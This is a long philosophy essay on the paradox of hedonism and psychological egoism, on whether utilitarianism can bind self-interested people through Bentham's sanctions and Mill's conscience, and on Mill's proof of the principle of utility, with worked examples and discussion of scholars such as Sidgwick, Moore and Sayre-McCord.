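In Sidgwick's view, Jones could still enjoy a hot bath, because the paradox hardly affects passive pleasures of the senses. It matters for active pleasures, such as study, art and kindness, which we can't enjoy fully while thinking mainly about our enjoyment. Sidgwick therefore called the pursuit of pleasure self-limiting rather than futile, meaning that a sensible hedonist will sometimes stop thinking about her goal.

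A psychological hedonist can accept all this and say that happy people want mountains and novels only as a means to happiness, and that Jones's mistake is not wanting them even as a means. Clare could get some of the pleasures of giving her sister a present this way, such as the thanks, the praise or the feeling of being generous, because they don't require her to care about her sister. But she can't take much pleasure in her sister's life going better unless she already wants it to go better, just as the card player could look forward to the pleasure of winning only once she cared about winning. Sidgwick came to the same conclusion about kindness.

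Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, argues that this may be true of any rational being, not just humans. If Butler was right that pleasure is closely tied to getting what we want, a rational being who wanted only pleasure would have trouble finding it, because she would have no other desires to satisfy. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is tied to desire this way, and examples like the cool breeze suggest the tie is looser than Butler thought.

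Dietz also points out that unselfish people can have the same problem. Imagine some friends who want nothing for its own sake except pleasure for all of them. They care about pizza, films or hiking only as ways to produce it. Each would be pleased if the others were enjoying themselves, but nobody has anything to enjoy. Mill's breakdown looks a little like this. He had devoted himself to improving other people's lives rather than chasing his own happiness. Reading Wordsworth's poems about the countryside helped him recover.

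### Caring as a way to be happy

Clare might therefore decide to become someone who cares about her sister for her sister's sake. People can do something like this. Sidgwick's bored man took up useful work to fill his time and ended up wanting it to succeed.

Dietz argues that a rational person won't want something for its own sake if she believes it isn't worth wanting for its own sake. If Clare is convinced that only pleasure is worth wanting in this way, she can't rationally have an ultimate desire for her sister to finish her degree or keep her house. She will be stuck with the paradox as long as she keeps her theory. Dietz treats this as a reason to doubt the theory, because he thinks a theory of what is worth wanting should work for rational people who believe it.

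Card games seem to be a counterexample. For an hour or two, players badly want to win without believing that winning matters in itself, and this isn't obviously irrational. Dietz could answer that players do think winning is worth wanting while the game lasts. But then Clare could presumably learn to think of her sister's degree the same way for much longer.

Suppose Clare succeeds. It would be odd to call her selfish just because she began by wanting to be happier, since a desire that began in self-interest can be for someone else's good. However, she may not have given up her original plan entirely. The philosopher Peter Railton suggested in 1984 that a sophisticated hedonist would still want her life as a whole to be as happy as possible, without asking whether each act would make her happy. For example, Clare might review her attachments every New Year and work on losing any that had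 made her miserable.

If her sister then became seriously ill and depressing to be with, Clare would start trying not to care about her. That would be selfish in the ordinary sense, even if she had made every earlier visit for her sister's sake. If Clare couldn't bring herself to do it, or refused to, she would have stopped putting her own happiness first. Her plan also has a practical weakness, because people are warier of a friend who holds such reviews. Feinberg similarly doubts that we can fully rely on people who behave well just to escape punishment or earn a reward. If Clare's sister found out about the reviews, she might well become less fond of Clare, who would lose some of the happiness the reviews were supposed to protect.

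## Whether utilitarianism can bind people who seek only their own happiness

Clare, who reviews her attachments every New Year, will go on caring about her sister only while that suits her plan for a happy life. A utilitarian would tell her to keep visiting for as long as the visits produced the most happiness overall, even if they made her own life worse. If psychological hedonism is true, everyone's ultimate aim is the same as Clare's, and it isn't obvious why anyone should take this advice. The worry can be put as an argument:

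1. People can act only for the sake of their own happiness.
2. A person ought to do something only if she can do it.
3. So nobody ought to promote the general happiness, except as a means to her own.

There are good reasons to doubt line 1. But Bentham accepted something very like it and was still a utilitarian, so it is worth asking what follows if he was right.

### What "ought implies can" rules out

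The first two lines rule out only a duty to be *moved* by the general happiness for its own sake. Line 3 would damage utilitarianism only if it meant that nobody has a duty to *do* what produces the most happiness unless it is also best for her, and that doesn't follow from the first two lines.

Tilley (2023), in *On Deducing Ethical Egoism from Psychological Egoism*, examines attempts to get from psychological egoism and *ought implies can* to ethical egoism. He takes psychological egoists to believe that a person can do an act only if she thinks it will serve her interests to some degree. He doesn't saddle them with the view that she must think it *best* for her, because people often grab an immediate benefit without asking whether something else would benefit them more. Adding *ought implies can* gives:

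> A person morally ought to do an act only if she believes that it will serve her interests to some degree.

This condition, which every duty must meet, is very different from ethical egoism, on which a person ought to do an act if and only if it is best for her. The condition concerns what she believes about her interests, which may be wrong. It requires only some benefit, not the greatest, and it does not imply that every act that meets it is a duty.

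Tilley argues that the two views conflict. If Anna saw no good in what was in fact best for her, ethical egoists would have to say that she ought to do it, but the principle above denies this. Some ethical egoists make a weaker claim, that an act is *permissible* if and only if nothing else would be better for the person. Tilley finds no conflict there, but the best derivation he can construct needs the premise that whatever a person believes will do her some good is at least as good for her as anything else she could do. That premise is false, because people can be wrong about what is good for them, as when someone regrets a third glass of wine.

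The principle also does little harm to utilitarianism. Anna would get 10 units of happiness from the concert and 6 from sitting with her sick friend, who would gain 12. Since she expects to get something out of the visit, the principle leaves her with a duty to make it. It would excuse her only from acts from which she expected no benefit. Egoists have spent centuries finding self-interested motives for acts such as rescuing pigs and jumping on grenades, and they must accept that people can perform any act they explain this way. They therefore cannot easily claim that many kind acts are impossible.

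Bentham himself held a stricter view, that people always do what they expect to make them happiest, so Anna will go to the concert if she knows the figures. If that means she *can't* visit her friend, she has no duty to, because *ought* implies *can*. But the same reasoning frees everyone else from every duty they have ever broken, since each of them did what they expected to make them happiest and, in this sense, could have done nothing else. Even by the standards of ethical egoism, the man who squandered his pension did nothing wrong. Since the argument rules out all wrongdoing, it is no more a problem for utilitarians than for anyone else.

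It is more natural to say that Anna can visit her friend but won't, since she knows the address and the buses are running. A cashier who wants the money more than he wants to be honest can still leave it in the till, and not feeling like it doesn't excuse him. Tilley makes a similar point about a person who would benefit from an act but has carelessly failed to notice. A psychological egoist will say that she won't do it until she notices, but can agree that she is able to do it in the ordinary sense.

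One version of the objection avoids the word "can". Tilley credits it to an anonymous referee:

1. A person ought to do an act only if she has a reason to do it.
2. She has a reason to do it only if it will bring about something she desires.
3. She desires only what she believes to be in her interest.
4. So if her beliefs about her interests are true, she ought to do an act only if it will bring about something in her interest.

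Tilley thinks this conclusion matters because it implies that someone who understands her own interests has no duty to relieve suffering when she would gain nothing by it. He suggests rejecting psychological egoism or, possibly, the claim that reasons depend on desires. A utilitarian who accepts psychological egoism has to reject the claim about reasons. She might say that a victim's pain gives the torturer a reason to stop, whether or not he wants to. Philosophers disagree about this. But even if Tilley's argument succeeds, Anna still has a duty to visit, because the visit would bring her some happiness.

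### A standard is not a motive

Tilley also discusses an argument from a textbook by the philosopher John Deigh. According to the argument, it makes no sense to prescribe acts that promote some end unless the person could have a motive to pursue that end. So if people can pursue only their own happiness, a moral principle can't sensibly prescribe the pursuit of anything else.

In trying to repair the argument, Tilley changes this premise so that the person needs only a motive to do the *acts*. That is much more plausible, and it makes a great difference. Suppose a city charges people to drive into the centre because the council wants cleaner air. It makes sense to tell drivers to leave their cars at home even if they care only about saving money. The rule is meant to make the air cleaner, but people can follow it without having that aim themselves.

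Mill answered critics of utilitarianism in much the same way in 1861. They complained that people can't always act from a wish to promote the interests of society, and he replied that they "confound the rule of action with the motive of it". Ethics tells us what our duties are, but no system of ethics requires us to do everything from a feeling of duty. He thought we do ninety-nine hundredths of our actions from other motives, and rightly, as long as the actions don't break the rule. Someone who saves a man from drowning does the right thing even if he hopes for a reward.

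A clergyman, J. Llewellyn Davies, objected to this example. He imagined a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and who pulls the man out in order to torture him. Davies thought that this rescue surely wasn't right. Mill agreed, but said that the tyrant differs from the ordinary rescuer in his *intention*, not just his motive. An intention is what a person sets out to do, and a motive is the feeling that makes him want to do it. The tyrant sets out to torture a man, and pulling him out of the water is the first step. A rescuer who wants a reward sets out to save a man's life, as does one who acts from kindness. Mill thought that their motives tell us something about their characters but don't affect whether the rescue was right.

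Even if Lincoln freed the piglets only for his own peace of mind, a utilitarian can still say he did the right thing. This answers the charge that utilitarians demand an impossible state of mind. But it doesn't give Anna a reason to miss her concert, and if Bentham was right about her, she will go.

### Bentham's three principles

Bentham's solution was to change what would make her happiest. He set out the plan in 1830 in the introduction to his *Constitutional Code*, which the Online Library of Liberty reprints as Bentham's *The Greatest Happiness of the Greatest Number*. It rests on three principles:

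- The *greatest happiness principle* states what ought to be. The proper end of government is the greatest happiness of everyone in the community or, where people's interests compete, of the greatest number.
- The *self-preference principle* states what is. In every act, a person does what he thinks at that moment will contribute most to his own happiness, whatever it does to anyone else's.
- The *junction-of-interests principle* states how to bring what is into line with what ought to be. Since nobody will act against what he takes to be his own interest, the law must make his interest and everyone's coincide.

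Bentham offered a thought experiment to anyone who doubted the self-preference principle. If A had sole care of B's happiness, B had sole care of A's, and everybody lived like this, he argued, the species would die out within months, if not days. This shows that people have to look after themselves most of the time, but not that they always put themselves first. Bentham had to make an exception for small children, who survive because somebody else looks after them.

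He may not have needed so strong a principle. Elsewhere in the same introduction he says only that self-interest outweighs all other interests "in the general tenor of life", and his remark about a bare majority shows that he thought an even weaker claim was enough for politics. Lawmakers can plan for egoists without believing that everyone is one, just as a shopkeeper fits a lock without believing that all his customers are thieves. Laws that would work for egoists should also work for most other people, since they too want to avoid prison.

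That isn't guaranteed, however. The toddlers who got a reward each time they helped were less helpful once the rewards stopped. If payment and punishment weaken people's other motives for behaving well, laws designed for egoists may turn more people into egoists.

### What it would take to move Anna

Bentham called the sources of pleasure and pain that can influence conduct *sanctions*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with four kinds and later added sympathy. Each could give Anna a motive to visit her friend:

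| Sanction | What might influence Anna |
|---|---|
| Physical | The concert hall is freezing and she would catch a cold |
| Political | The state fines people who neglect sick friends |
| Moral | Her other friends would think badly of her |
| Religious | She expects God to punish her |
| Sympathy | The thought of her friend alone is painful to her |

Suppose that her figures of 10 and 6 already include any of these that apply, and that a legislator wants to add a penalty for going to the concert. Let *F* be the unhappiness that the penalty would cause her and *p* the probability that she will have to suffer it. She will visit her friend if

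10 − *pF* < 6, which means that *pF* > 4.

The probability multiplied by the size of the penalty must exceed the 4 units of happiness that she gives up by visiting. One of Bentham's rules for legislators was that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, and the less certain the punishment is, the larger it has to be:

| Chance of suffering the penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| Certain | more than 4 |
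| 1 in 2 | more than 8 |
| 1 in 10 | more than 40 |
| 1 in 100 | more than 400 |

Anna responds to how likely she thinks a penalty is, not how likely it really is. A penalty she has never heard of won't influence her, but a rumour of inspectors might. Bentham also thought that a distant pain influences people less than a near one, so a fine payable next year might have to be larger still.

Penalties cause unhappiness, which a utilitarian has to count. If *pF* is just over 4, each person like Anna who defies the rule loses a little over 4 units on average to penalties, while each one it persuades raises the total by 8, from 10 to 18. The rule therefore does more good than harm if it persuades more than about a third of them, not counting the cost of enforcing it.

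That cost would be enormous, because inspectors would have to find out how ill each friend was and how much she wanted company. If Anna's friend has only a cold and would gain just 3 from the visit, the concert is the better choice overall, but the same penalty would push Anna to visit. Law works better for duties that outsiders can check, such as paying taxes. For friendship, it makes more sense to rely on the opinion of people who know both Anna and her friend and can tell how ill the friend is.

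Even a perfect set of penalties may seem inadequate, since it would get Anna to the bedside without giving her a duty to be there. Bentham would have denied that there was any further duty to give her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thought words such as "obligation" had meaning only when translated into the pleasures and pains that particular people experience or expect. Taken strictly, this seems to imply that Anna has no obligation until somebody attaches a penalty to the concert, and that a wicked law with a heavy enough penalty creates an obligation to obey it. Utilitarians do better to say that Anna ought to visit, with or without a penalty, because visiting produces the most happiness, and that the penalty gives her a motive to do so.

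### Why would selfish rulers make good laws?

If everyone prefers their own happiness, so do the people who write the laws. Bentham wrote that the actual end of every government is the greatest happiness of those who govern. He called an interest that conflicts with the general interest a *sinister interest*, and he believed he had encountered many of these when the British government dropped his plan for a new kind of prison after years of work.

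Bentham saw two ways to stop a ruler from pursuing a sinister interest. One is to set a stronger interest against it, such as the fear of punishment. The other is to take away his power to do harm, because nobody has an interest in attempting what he believes he can't do. Neither works on an absolute monarch. No one in the country can punish him, and no one can tempt him with a reward, since he can already have anything they might offer. Bentham concluded that monarchy could never be a good form of government.

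Bentham's answer was representative democracy. A member of parliament who wants to keep his seat has to please the voters, and if nearly everyone can vote, pleasing the voters comes close to serving everyone's interest. Bentham wanted a secret ballot, and annual elections so that members would never be far from losing their seats. Every official would have a superior who could punish him for doing his job badly, and any official could be prosecuted. The government would have to publish its records, and a free press would report on them. Bentham called the public that read and discussed these reports the *Public Opinion Tribunal*. It could disgrace an official at any time, whereas voters had to wait for an election.

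This is a serious answer, but it makes rulers serve the majority rather than everyone. Suppose a measure would give 60 voters 1 unit of happiness each and take 3 units from each of the other 40. A self-interested electorate would pass it, even though it would reduce total happiness by 60 units. Bentham came to see that his phrase "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" could seem to justify sacrificing a minority in this way, and he thought such sacrifices lowered the total. He also argued that a reason for sacrificing one person is always a reason for sacrificing another. That argument might sway self-interested voters who expected to be in the minority next time, but it would not sway a majority that felt secure.

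The voters also have to keep watch, and Anna's arithmetic applies to them too. Suppose good government is worth 1,000 units a year to a voter, and her reading the ministry's accounts has a one-in-a-million chance of improving it. Reading them is then worth a thousandth of a unit to her, so she would rather go to a concert. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Bentham expected the Tribunal to consist of well-informed people who cared about the issues. It adds that he didn't consider that a press dominated by one class might mislead them, or that governments might secretly restrict what they could find out.

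Existing rulers also have little reason to introduce such a system. Bentham could tell them that Britain risked revolution without reform, an argument that ought to work on an egoist. But he had to explain his own behaviour too, since he had spent years drafting a constitution for any nation that would have it. He asked himself why he wanted the greatest happiness of everyone, and answered that a government with that aim would contribute most to his *own* greatest happiness. As proof, he pointed to the enormous labour he had put into the work.

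If we believe him, Bentham was an egoist who took so much pleasure in other people's happiness that he worked for it without needing the threat of a penalty. He didn't think he could argue anyone else into feeling this way. He explained that when he said the greatest happiness ought to be the end of government, he was only expressing his own wish. He thought a reader who didn't share it would be wasting his time with the book, unless he wanted to learn how to thwart the plan. So Bentham's scheme needs people who already have the wish, both to set it up and to keep it from being corrupted.

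### Mill's conscience

Mill tried to explain where such people would come from. He had faced the problem himself during his breakdown at twenty, when he still held the utilitarian standard but no longer cared whether anyone met it. The introduction to the Online Library of Liberty's *Mill on Ethics & Religion* suggests that the breakdown brought home to him a common objection to utilitarianism, that it provides no source of obligation.

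By 1861 Mill thought the objection applied equally to every moral standard. A person can always ask why she should follow the rules she grew up with, and utilitarians can appeal to the same rewards and punishments as everyone else. He called the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure, from other people or from God, *external* sanctions. He thought the *internal* sanction was also the same for every standard. It is a pain in one's own mind that comes with breaking a duty and returns afterwards as remorse.

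Upbringing determines which acts set off this pain. Mill admitted that early training can attach it to almost anything, however absurd or harmful. But he thought that a wholly artificial conscience would break down once an educated person analysed it, while a utilitarian conscience should last because it builds on a natural desire for unity with other people.

Living together strengthens the desire for unity with others. People can deal with one another as equals only if they take everyone's interests into account, and working together leads them to see their aims as shared. Eventually a person thinks of herself as someone who naturally considers others. Even a man without this feeling has every reason to encourage it in his neighbours, since he benefits from their kindness. Mill imagined the feeling of unity being taught like a religion, through schools, laws and public opinion. He worried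 that this would be so effective that it would leave people too little freedom.

Conscience has a great practical advantage over the law. Suppose that Anna's upbringing makes her feel 5 units of remorse if she goes to the concert. Going is now worth 5 to her and visiting is worth 6, so she visits. An inspector who caught one offender in ten would have to threaten her with a penalty of more than 40 units to get the same result, whereas she would feel remorse every time she went. Her remorse can also depend on whether her friend has pneumonia or a cold, as far as Anna can tell which it is.

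If a woman skips a concert to visit a friend because she wants to avoid remorse, she is still an egoist, and Mill has only found a penalty that is easy to impose. But she may instead want her friend to have company, and feel remorse when she neglects her because she wants this. A pill that prevented the remorse would distinguish the two cases. If she only wanted to avoid remorse, she would take the pill and go to the concert. If she wants her friend to have company, the pill would not give her what she wants.

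Mill considered a similar case, in which someone decides that his conscience is only a feeling in his mind and tries to get rid of it because it is inconvenient. Mill replied that people who believe in objective moral laws silence their consciences just as easily. That is a fair defence of utilitarianism against its rivals, but it doesn't describe a person with the feeling of unity. Mill says that someone who had this feeling perfectly would never want a benefit for himself that left other people out. Such a person's desire is partly for others to be better off, so it isn't egoistic by May's test of who has to benefit.

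So if Mill's training fully succeeded, psychological egoism would be false, at least of the people who had received it. If human nature makes that impossible, the training could still produce people who dread remorse, but they would behave well only until they could take the pill. Mill thought that in most people of his day the feeling of unity was much weaker than their selfish feelings, and that many lacked it entirely. Only external sanctions, such as Bentham's fines and elections, would work on them.

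### Students who think everyone is selfish

Mill's plan depends on teachers, and some of their students arrive believing that morality is self-interest in disguise. Balg (2026), in *The problem of student egoism and its implications for ethics education*, argues that this belief could seriously hamper ethics teaching. Students are more likely to say that Mother Teresa helped the poor for her own sake, or that the powerful invented morality to control the weak, than to defend a worked-out theory. They seldom distinguish claims about what people do from claims about what they should do.

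Nobody knows how common this is. Balg reports no new data and says targeted studies are missing. He relies on the impressions of philosophy teachers and on some older psychological research, which found that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. It also found that people feel uncomfortable about seeming too altruistic and exaggerate their selfish motives when they explain themselves, as Lincoln may have done in his account of the pigs.

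Balg also builds on Putman's *Virtue Theory and the Self* (1998), which gives four reasons why ethical egoism appeals to undergraduates. Their identities are unsettled, few have anyone else to look after, advertising encourages it, and egoism lets them seem tolerant because they needn't judge anybody. Balg adds Ayn Rand's novels and the selfish "economic man" of economics courses, a simplifying assumption that students may mistake for a fact.

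Balg's main concern is that such students won't join in ethical discussion. Someone who thinks there are no moral truths may find it pointless. Balg thinks a student egoist is more likely to find it naïve, because her teachers keep debating what people owe one another and ignore what she takes to be an obvious fact about human nature. This prediction is plausible but still needs testing in classrooms.

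Plante (2025), in *Three Realistic Principles for Nurturing Ethical Prosocial Behavior*, recommends accepting that people are egoists, finding ways to merge their egoism with the common good, and socially engineering ethical behaviour. This is close to Bentham's programme. Balg wants students to take egoism seriously as a philosophical position but ideally to give it up, because he thinks that, like racism and sexism, it is false and immoral. That comparison may suit the view that people *should* care only about themselves, but it doesn't suit psychological egoism, which is a claim about motives that a kind person could believe with regret.

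Balg proposes that teachers begin with slogans about putting yourself first, contrast them with commandments such as "love your neighbour as yourself", and then show that the main moral theories share an idea of impartiality supported by good arguments. That could persuade a student who thinks selfishness is reasonable, but one who thinks it is unavoidable could accept all of this and still say that nobody can live that way. The teacher could reply that even if Mother Teresa lived that way for her own sake, she still did so, and it is therefore evidently possible.

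## Mill's argument from each person's happiness to everyone's

Upbringing can attach remorse to almost anything, as Mill admitted, so the fact that people could learn to feel guilty about neglecting the general happiness doesn't show that they ought to promote it. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, tries to show this in his fourth chapter. His argument has three steps:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires her own happiness, so happiness is a good.
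2. Each person's happiness is a good to that person, so the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.
3. People desire nothing that is not either a part of their happiness or a means to it, so happiness is the *only* thing that is good as an end.

Mill makes the first two steps in one notorious paragraph. Sayre-McCord (2001) opens *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility* by asking how many serious mistakes a brilliant philosopher can make in a single paragraph, and remarks that many people think Mill answered the question by example.

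Mill didn't call this a proof in the ordinary sense. We can prove that a medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but if someone asks why health is good, we soon have nothing further to appeal to. He thought we could still give a thoughtful person reasons that would lead her to accept or reject a claim about ultimate ends.

### Visible, audible, desirable

Mill says the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he says, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.

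Moore replied that "visible" means *able* to be seen, but "desirable" means *worthy* of desire, just as the detestable is what we ought to detest, not what we are able to detest. What people actually desire therefore seems a poor test of what is desirable, since people have bad desires as well as good ones.

Moore thought Mill had made the even worse mistake of defining "good" as "desired". He called this the *naturalistic fallacy*, the attempt to define goodness in terms of some natural fact. If "we ought to desire happiness" meant only "we do desire happiness", he said, Mill would be telling us what we do and not what we ought to do. There would also be no need to look for motives to do good, because we would already desire whatever was good.

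These objections to the definition are strong, but they are also reasons to doubt that Mill accepted it. He had spent the previous chapter looking for motives, and he used the word "evidence".

Sayre-McCord builds his defence on that word. On his reading, when we desire something it seems good to us, much as a tomato looks red. "Good" doesn't mean "desired", just as "red" doesn't mean "looks red to someone". But the way things look is evidence of how they are, and we would have no idea of colour if we couldn't see. Appearances can mislead. A white shirt looks red under a red lamp, and an enemy's suffering looks good to someone who wants revenge. Mill only needs to claim that a desire is evidence that its object is good until we find a reason to discount it.

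Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, sees a difficulty with this reading. Mill compared "desirable" with "visible", not with "red", and a tomato looks red to us but doesn't look visible. Orsi suggests Mill meant that we infer what is really there from what appears to be there, and what is really good from what appears good. This interpretation is generous, but the argument doesn't depend on an exact comparison with eyesight.

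The word "sole" is a bigger problem. Orsi asks us to suppose that nobody minded people destroying trees for fun. If desires and aversions are the *only* evidence of what is good or bad, there would be no evidence that destroying the trees was bad, which many people will find hard to believe.

Feldblyum (2024), in *Classic Hedonism Reconsidered*, explains how Mill could separate good evidence from bad. Feldblyum defends *classic hedonism*, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, as a serious option. Mill was an empiricist who thought all knowledge rests on experience, so he had to support even his most basic claims by examining experience. We should therefore ask whether our opinions survive once we understand why we hold them. In Feldblyum's example, someone who thinks Justin Bieber is a mediocre singer discovers that his only reason is jealousy. Bieber may still be mediocre,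 but the man has lost his reason for thinking so. According to Feldblyum, our desire for pleasure passes this test, because however hard we examine it, we find nothing that makes us stop thinking pleasure worth wanting.

That seems right, and it makes the first step defensible. But the step shows only that happiness is *one* good thing, which few of Mill's critics would deny.

Other defences of this step establish less for Mill. Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, accepts that "desirable" means "desired" once a chain of reasons ends. The inference is then a tautology, as Moore complained. This wouldn't have bothered Mill, who thought that no deductive proof tells us anything new, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped the proof would give a reason to value happiness. Other scholars take Mill to mean that happiness is the only thing we can desire as an end, and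 so the only thing we could have a duty to desire. Sayre-McCord objects that this gives us no positive reason to think happiness good; the only thing we can desire as an end might still not be good.

### From each person's happiness to everyone's

Sidgwick granted, for the sake of argument, that whatever people desire is desirable, but he thought the second step failed. Mill offers the general happiness as a rule of conduct, so he must mean that each of us ought to aim at it. But he has shown only that each of us desires our own happiness. If each person desires a different part of the general happiness, it doesn't follow that anyone desires the whole. So by Mill's own test there is no evidence that the general happiness is desirable.

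A race has the same structure. Every runner wants to win, but it doesn't follow that anyone wants every runner to win. The philosopher F. H. Bradley, whom Sayre-McCord quotes, put the objection more rudely, telling Mill's disciples to choose between two readings. Mill argued either that because everybody desires his own pleasure, everybody desires his own pleasure, or that because everybody desires his own pleasure, everybody desires everyone else's.

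Mill had already rejected both. In June 1868 he answered Henry Jones, a reader who had asked him about the sentence, in a letter now in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVI*. He meant only that since A's happiness is a good, B's is a good, C's is a good and so on, "the sum of all these goods must be a good." He hadn't meant that every person's happiness is a good to every other person, though he thought it would be one in a good state of society and education.

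So Mill wasn't claiming that anybody desires the total. But in the book he calls each person's happiness a good *to that person*, while in the letter he calls A's happiness simply a good. Suppose a visit would delight Anna's friend, and Anna doesn't care. The visit would be good to the friend, but why should Anna agree that it would be good?

Sayre-McCord answers by distinguishing two ways of wanting something. I might want a cake because I think it is good, and that it is good to have good things, or I might care only about its being *mine*. He thinks Mill assumed that people want happiness in the first way. If Anna wants to be happy because happiness seems good to her, she must admit that her friend's happiness is good too, whether or not she benefits from it herself. Kant argued similarly that each of us regards our own rational nature as an end, for a reason that applies equally to everyone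 else's.

This is the best reply to Sidgwick, but it needs a premise Mill never stated. If what seems good to Anna is that *she* is happy, she can admit that her friend feels the same way about herself, and conclude only that each person's happiness is good for that person. Sayre-McCord doesn't claim to have ruled this out. Moore thought the idea of a good that is only mine made no sense, but that is a separate argument about egoism.

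It is also unclear how much Mill was trying to prove. Sayre-McCord reports that Roger Crisp takes the letter to show that Mill didn't mean to prove that the general happiness is an appropriate end for each individual. If Crisp is right, Mill never tried to close Sidgwick's gap. Sidgwick closed it himself with a principle he called *Rational Benevolence*, which he thought self-evident. Sayre-McCord's premise serves much the same purpose, and a reader who rejects one will probably reject the other.

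Even if the sum of everyone's happiness is a good, it doesn't follow that only the size of the sum matters. Suppose we can give two people 5 units of happiness each, or give one of them 11 and the other none. Utilitarians prefer the second option, but someone who thinks that equal shares matter could accept everything in Mill's letter and still prefer the first.

### How money and virtue become parts of happiness

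So far Mill has argued that happiness is good, but utilitarianism requires it to be the only thing good as an end. By his own test, he therefore has to show that people never ultimately desire anything else. He admits that some people seem to desire virtue for its own sake, and that many seem to still want money after they have stopped wanting the things it buys.

Mill explains this by association. Money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it only for what it can buy. But they spend so many years connecting money with everything else they want that they come to want the money itself. A rich old man may not want to travel, eat well or leave anything to his relatives, and still eagerly check his bank balance every morning. Fame and power are similar, although they also bring some immediate pleasure.

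Mill thinks we come to value virtue in the same way. A child tells the truth to stay out of trouble, and in time may grow to love honesty for its own sake. Honesty is then part of her happiness rather than a means to it. Happiness, he says, is "not an abstract idea, but a concrete whole", and music, health, money and virtue can all be among its parts. A music lover listens for the sake of the music, and her enjoyment of it is part of her happiness.

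Mill adds that utilitarians should tolerate the acquired love of money only until it does more harm than good, because it often makes people a nuisance to their neighbours. They should encourage the love of virtue, which is also acquired, as much as possible, because nothing makes a person more useful to others.

Moore was scathing about Mill's claim that money can be part of happiness. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore said the claim would put the actual coins in the miser's mind, among his pleasant feelings. If we can say that, Moore argued, we can also say that a cab-horse is the same thing as St Paul's Cathedral. He accused Mill of passing off a means to happiness as a part of it and hoping the public wouldn't notice.

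The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests a more charitable explanation. Mill uses "pleasure" sometimes for a feeling and sometimes for an activity that causes the feeling, as when someone says that surfing is her greatest pleasure. In the second sense, owning money could also be a pleasure, even though it is not itself a feeling.

But the two senses of happiness have different consequences for psychological hedonism. If happiness consists of feelings, the miser ultimately wants the pleasure of being rich, and his gold is a means to it. This is consistent with psychological hedonism, but Mill can no longer say that people want money or virtue for its own sake. If happiness consists of the things a person enjoys, the miser can want the gold itself, but then psychological hedonism is false, because he ultimately wants gold, not a feeling.

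Suppose we offered a miser a chest of perfect forgeries in exchange for his gold, along with a small payment and a hypnotist to convince him that the forgeries were real. If he wants only the pleasure of having gold, he should accept. Most misers would presumably refuse.

Mill's text can be read as either supporting or rejecting psychological egoism. He says that people who love virtue for its own sake do so because being conscious of it is a pleasure, or because being conscious of lacking it is a pain. He also insists that they love it "disinterestedly". Sidgwick read him as a psychological egoist. The Stanford Encyclopedia disagrees, partly because of what Mill wrote elsewhere. In notes on a book by his father, James Mill, he said that the pleasure we take in someone else's pleasure is certainly our own, but that it would be a mistake to think we consciously refer it to ourselves. In 1833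 he wrote that Bentham's claim that people always follow their interests meant only that they do what they feel most disposed to do.

This doesn't defend psychological hedonism. Mill still said that people desire nothing but happiness, but he gave up the theory's central claim, that they ultimately want only a feeling of their own.

Counting so many things as part of happiness also creates a problem. *The Schadenfreude Objection to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's Defense of Mill's Principle of Utility* argues that the objection from schadenfreude, or pleasure at other people's misfortunes, will be devastating to Mill's argument unless someone can deflect it. If a man desires his rival's ruin for its own sake, then by Mill's test he has some evidence that the ruin is good in itself. Mill could answer that the rival's aversion to being ruined is evidence on the other side, and that we should discount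 desires that come from envy. That is reasonable, but it means that we can't show something is good just by showing that it is part of someone's happiness.

### Is desiring a thing the same as finding it pleasant?

Mill had one more argument for his third step. He claimed that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact", and that people can desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant they find the idea of it. He said this was a question of fact that people could settle by practised observation of themselves and others, and he expected hardly anyone to dispute it.

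Sayre-McCord does dispute Mill's psychological claim, and his doubts about it are the main reason he calls his defence only "more than half-hearted". He finds it hard to see why Mill thought the evidence would support so strong a claim.

Moore noticed that Mill treats *thinking of a thing as pleasant* and *finding the idea of it pleasant* as the same. A mountaineer may be delighted by the idea of a winter climb that he expects to be cold, frightening and painful throughout. He finds the idea pleasant, but he doesn't think of the climb as pleasant. If Mill means only that the idea of what we want always pleases us, he may be right, but that pleasure, which Moore found in the thought of a glass of port, isn't what we want.

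Mill himself also recognised exceptions, which Orsi has collected. In his notes on his father's book, Mill says that a desire includes a push towards action as well as an idea of pleasure, which explains why an unsatisfied desire is painful. So desiring something can't be exactly the same as finding it pleasant. He also describes people at the edge of a precipice who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off, though the idea horrifies them. Orsi replies that Mill never calls this impulse a desire.

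Habit is harder to explain away. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill says a person of settled virtue carries out her purposes without thinking of the pleasure they will bring, and keeps to them even when they bring more pain than pleasure. In *A System of Logic* he goes further and says we may continue to desire an action after we have stopped finding any pleasure in it. Orsi suggests that the thought of *not* doing it may still be painful, as when someone who no longer enjoys his job hates the idea of resigning. Where even this pain is missing, Orsi thinks the desire is a by-product of the habit and does not explain the action.

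That may be the best way to make Mill's view consistent. Mill's own answer was that doing something from habit is no reason to think it good in itself. He valued a habit of virtue because other people can rely on it.

Feldblyum thinks that scholars have found two plausible readings of Mill's claim that "pleasant" and "desirable" are the same. On the first reading, for something to be pleasant *is* for us to want more of it for its own sake, a view some philosophers of pleasure hold today. On the second, Mill was stating a psychological law that we want a thing for its own sake only if we think of it as pleasant in some way. Feldblyum argues that both readings lead to classic hedonism, so anyone who takes empiricism and either view of pleasure seriously should take classic hedonism seriously too.

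This shows that Mill wasn't making an elementary mistake, but neither reading fully establishes his conclusion. If "pleasant" means "wanted for its own sake", then a father who wants his daughter to have his house after he dies counts as finding that pleasant, although he will feel nothing by then. On that definition, "only pleasant things are good" is no longer a claim about feelings, and Bentham would hardly have recognised it as hedonism.

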